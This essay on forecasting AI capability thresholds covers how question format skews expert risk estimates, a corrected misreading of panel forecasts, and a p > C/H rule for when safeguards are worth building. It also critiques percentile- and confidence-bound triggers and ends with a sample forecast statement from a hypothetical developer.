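The probability people give can depend heavily on how they are asked for it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that the median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000 smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

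The format and the examples changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. People answering in percentages may avoid figures with many zeros after the decimal point, and the lightning example may have suggested that the right answer was tiny. For a rare event, it makes sense to ask in both formats, show people that 5% is the same as 1 in 20, and let them reconcile their answers.

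A second dispute was about what an answer meant. In November 2025, the institute announced that the average expert on its standing panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality.

Bouchard first objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no slower option. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best match" also covers outcomes slower than that scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are reasonable, but the choice of scenarios may still have influenced the answers, and the institute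 would have to try a different set to find out.

Bouchard's later objection was more serious. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario will answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that vote share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Murphy initially defended presenting the results as probabilities and explained that asking about the panel's future verdict made it possible to reward accurate answers. After another forum user, titotal, took up the argument, the institute accepted that it had erred. By 2 December it had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

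Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 40% chance of crossing a threshold. She expects 90% of a panel to say the developer crossed it if it did, and 20% to say so if it didn't. She should then predict a vote share of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. If she reported that as her probability of crossing, she would overstate her forecast by 8 percentage points.

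### One number or a range?

Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One is waiting for an outside test, which she thinks has a 40% chance of raising her probability to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. The weighted average of those outcomes is 30%; if it weren't, she should change her forecast now. The other expects no new evidence that would move him outside 25% to 35%. The two forecasts are equivalent for a single bet today, but the difference in how far they might move matters to somebody who could wait before betting.

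A range around a probability can also mean other things, such as disagreement within a panel or the spread of a simulation's results, so the forecaster has to say which. The range of 35% to 55% for whether Anthropic had doubled its pace came mostly from different choices of baseline, but also from evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's report.

Giving only a range makes it easy to avoid commitment. A developer that announces a probability "between 5% and 60%" will seem right whatever happens, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast. If its policy requires action at 20%, it can cite the low end to justify delay and the high end to claim credit for caution. The developer can address this by publishing one number, which others can score, along with the range and an explanation of what would move the forecast to each end.

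The explanation matters because people may not know whether a range is wide. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers' sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly. Width did make a difference when Budescu and colleagues tested probabilities, which are easier to judge because they always lie between 0% and 100%. Readers who saw the IPCC's range for "very likely" typically responded with a range 23 percentage points wide, compared with 11 points for those who saw a narrower one.

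### When a small probability justifies action

Suppose there is a probability p that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Safeguards would cost C, and if the model has crossed, they would avert harm worth H. Without safeguards the expected loss is pH, and with them the developer pays C. It should therefore act when pH > C, or

p > C/H.

At a 5% chance of a crossing, safeguards are worth having if they cost less than a twentieth of the harm they would avert. If that harm is $10 billion, they are worth up to $500 million. The developer should act even though the model has probably not crossed, for the same reason that people insure houses that probably won't burn down. (The 20% trigger worked out earlier for Anthropic's monitoring follows the same rule, with C equal to a fifth of H.)

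H includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent 30% of the $10 billion, H is $3 billion, and spending $500 million makes sense only if the probability is above 17%. If they would prevent all of it, but the developer counts only the tenth of the harm it would bear itself, the probability at which it acts rises from 5% to 50%. This is a good reason for governments, or at least somebody other than the developer, to help set the trigger.

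Estimating H is difficult. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, though they chose many of the inputs for illustration. The result is proportional to a baseline of $500 billion for all cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Such uncertainty changes a decision only if the range of estimates includes the point at which the decision would change. Even at the low end, the added harm would be almost $14 billion, far above the $1 billion they use as a reference.

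Waiting for more evidence may be worthwhile when that evidence could move the probability across the trigger for acting. Suppose safeguards cost 20 units and would avert a loss of 100 if the forecast event occurred, so the trigger is 20%. One forecaster puts the probability at 30% and expects a test to move it to either 60% or 10%. Acting now would cost her 20 units. If she waits, there is a 40% chance that she will install the safeguards anyway, at a cost of 20, and a 60% chance that she will go without them, at an expected loss of 10. The average is 14, so waiting saves 6 units, minus whatever the delay itself costs. A second forecaster, whose probability will stay between 25% and 35%, saves nothing by waiting because he would install the safeguards in any case.

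The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. Changing the format of a survey question was enough to shift the estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which would reduce the justified spending by a factor of 750,000. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, but also that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. A developer can still calculate C/H and ask whether its probability could plausibly be on the other side of that ratio, which is often easier than defending an exact figure.

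### Triggers at a percentile

Some of these judgements can go into the threshold itself. In their July 2026 proposal for common thresholds, Anterola and colleagues suggest a trigger for biological risk based on a simulation of expert estimates. It would require stronger safeguards if AI raised an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. With that factor, the trigger would apply once there was at least a 10% chance that the true factor was above 2. Under the decision rule, 10% is right if safeguards cost a tenth of the harm they avert, and 5% (the 95th percentile) is right if they cost a twentieth.

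With such a trigger, weak evidence leads to more caution. Suppose the central estimate is a factor of 1.4. If the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is 0.2, the 90th percentile is 1.8 and the developer does not have to act. If it is 0.3, the 90th percentile is just over 2 and the developer must act. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to run better tests.

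The developer also has a reason to understate its uncertainty, and it can easily do so by ignoring correlations between errors. Suppose the 1.4 is the typical estimate of nine experts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The 90th percentile is 1.7 if the developer treats their errors as independent, but 2.3 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The chance that the factor is above 2 rises from 2% to 19%. A percentile trigger therefore needs to specify both the percentile and how to account for correlation.

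Anterola and colleagues call the biological trigger a target for now. They want it to depend on help with the stages that still limit attackers, such as obtaining materials and delivering a weapon, but nobody has yet collected suitable expert estimates for those stages.

Their cyber trigger instead applies if the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, is above zero. They chose a bound so that the result wouldn't depend on a single noisy run, but it still does. With the exact binomial interval they specify, one success in ten runs gives a lower bound of 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs, and so be missed, 60% of the time. Using the upper bound would catch nearly every model, since even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of 31%. A better version would set a success rate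 that matters, say 10%, and require safeguards until the developer can show that the model is below it.

The third trigger, for AI research, has no allowance for uncertainty. It applies if a company's capability score rises at least five times as fast as its baseline over at least three months. Anterola and colleagues calculate a ratio of 2.7 for Mythos Preview, based on a gain of 16 points in 134 days. They could read the scores only approximately, and an error of two points in the gain would put the ratio anywhere from 2.3 to 3.0. That whole range is well below 5, but if the trigger were 2.5, the error could change whether it applied.

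### A model statement

Suppose a hypothetical developer called Larkfield has a cyber threshold named Level 2. At the end of 2026, it could publish this:

> Larkfield estimates a 20% chance that, by 31 December 2027, one of its models will be able to take over a well-defended company network without human help, as described in Level 2 of version 3 of its policy. The chance that Larkfield will formally declare a crossing by then is 24%, assuming an 80% chance of declaring a real crossing in time and a 10% chance of declaring one by mistake. A statement that the company cannot rule out a crossing does not count as a declaration. Past crossings in the industry suggest a rate of about 20% a year. Larkfield's current model completed 3 of 40 simulated attacks, which raised the estimate, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, which lowered it by about as much. The 40 runs used only eight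 networks, and runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so Larkfield treats them as about 13 independent runs. All the runs used software from one contractor, which also tests at least two competitors. If that software holds models back, Larkfield's estimate and its competitors' estimates are all too low. Four forecasters agreed on roughly 20%, but they had read the same results, so Larkfield counts their forecasts as little more than one. If four competitors have the same 20% chance and the correlation between the companies' progress is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five crosses is about 49%, and the chance that all five do is about 2%. With correlations from 0.2 to 0.8, the first figure would range from 60% down to 37%. In March, outside testers will run the model on new networks with active defenders. Larkfield sees a 20% chance that the model will complete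 an attack, which would raise the estimate to 45%. Otherwise, the estimate will fall to about 14%. The Level 2 safeguards would cost about a tenth of the harm they would avert after a crossing, so they are worth building at any probability above 10%. The estimate will stay above that whatever happens in March, so Larkfield is starting work on them now.
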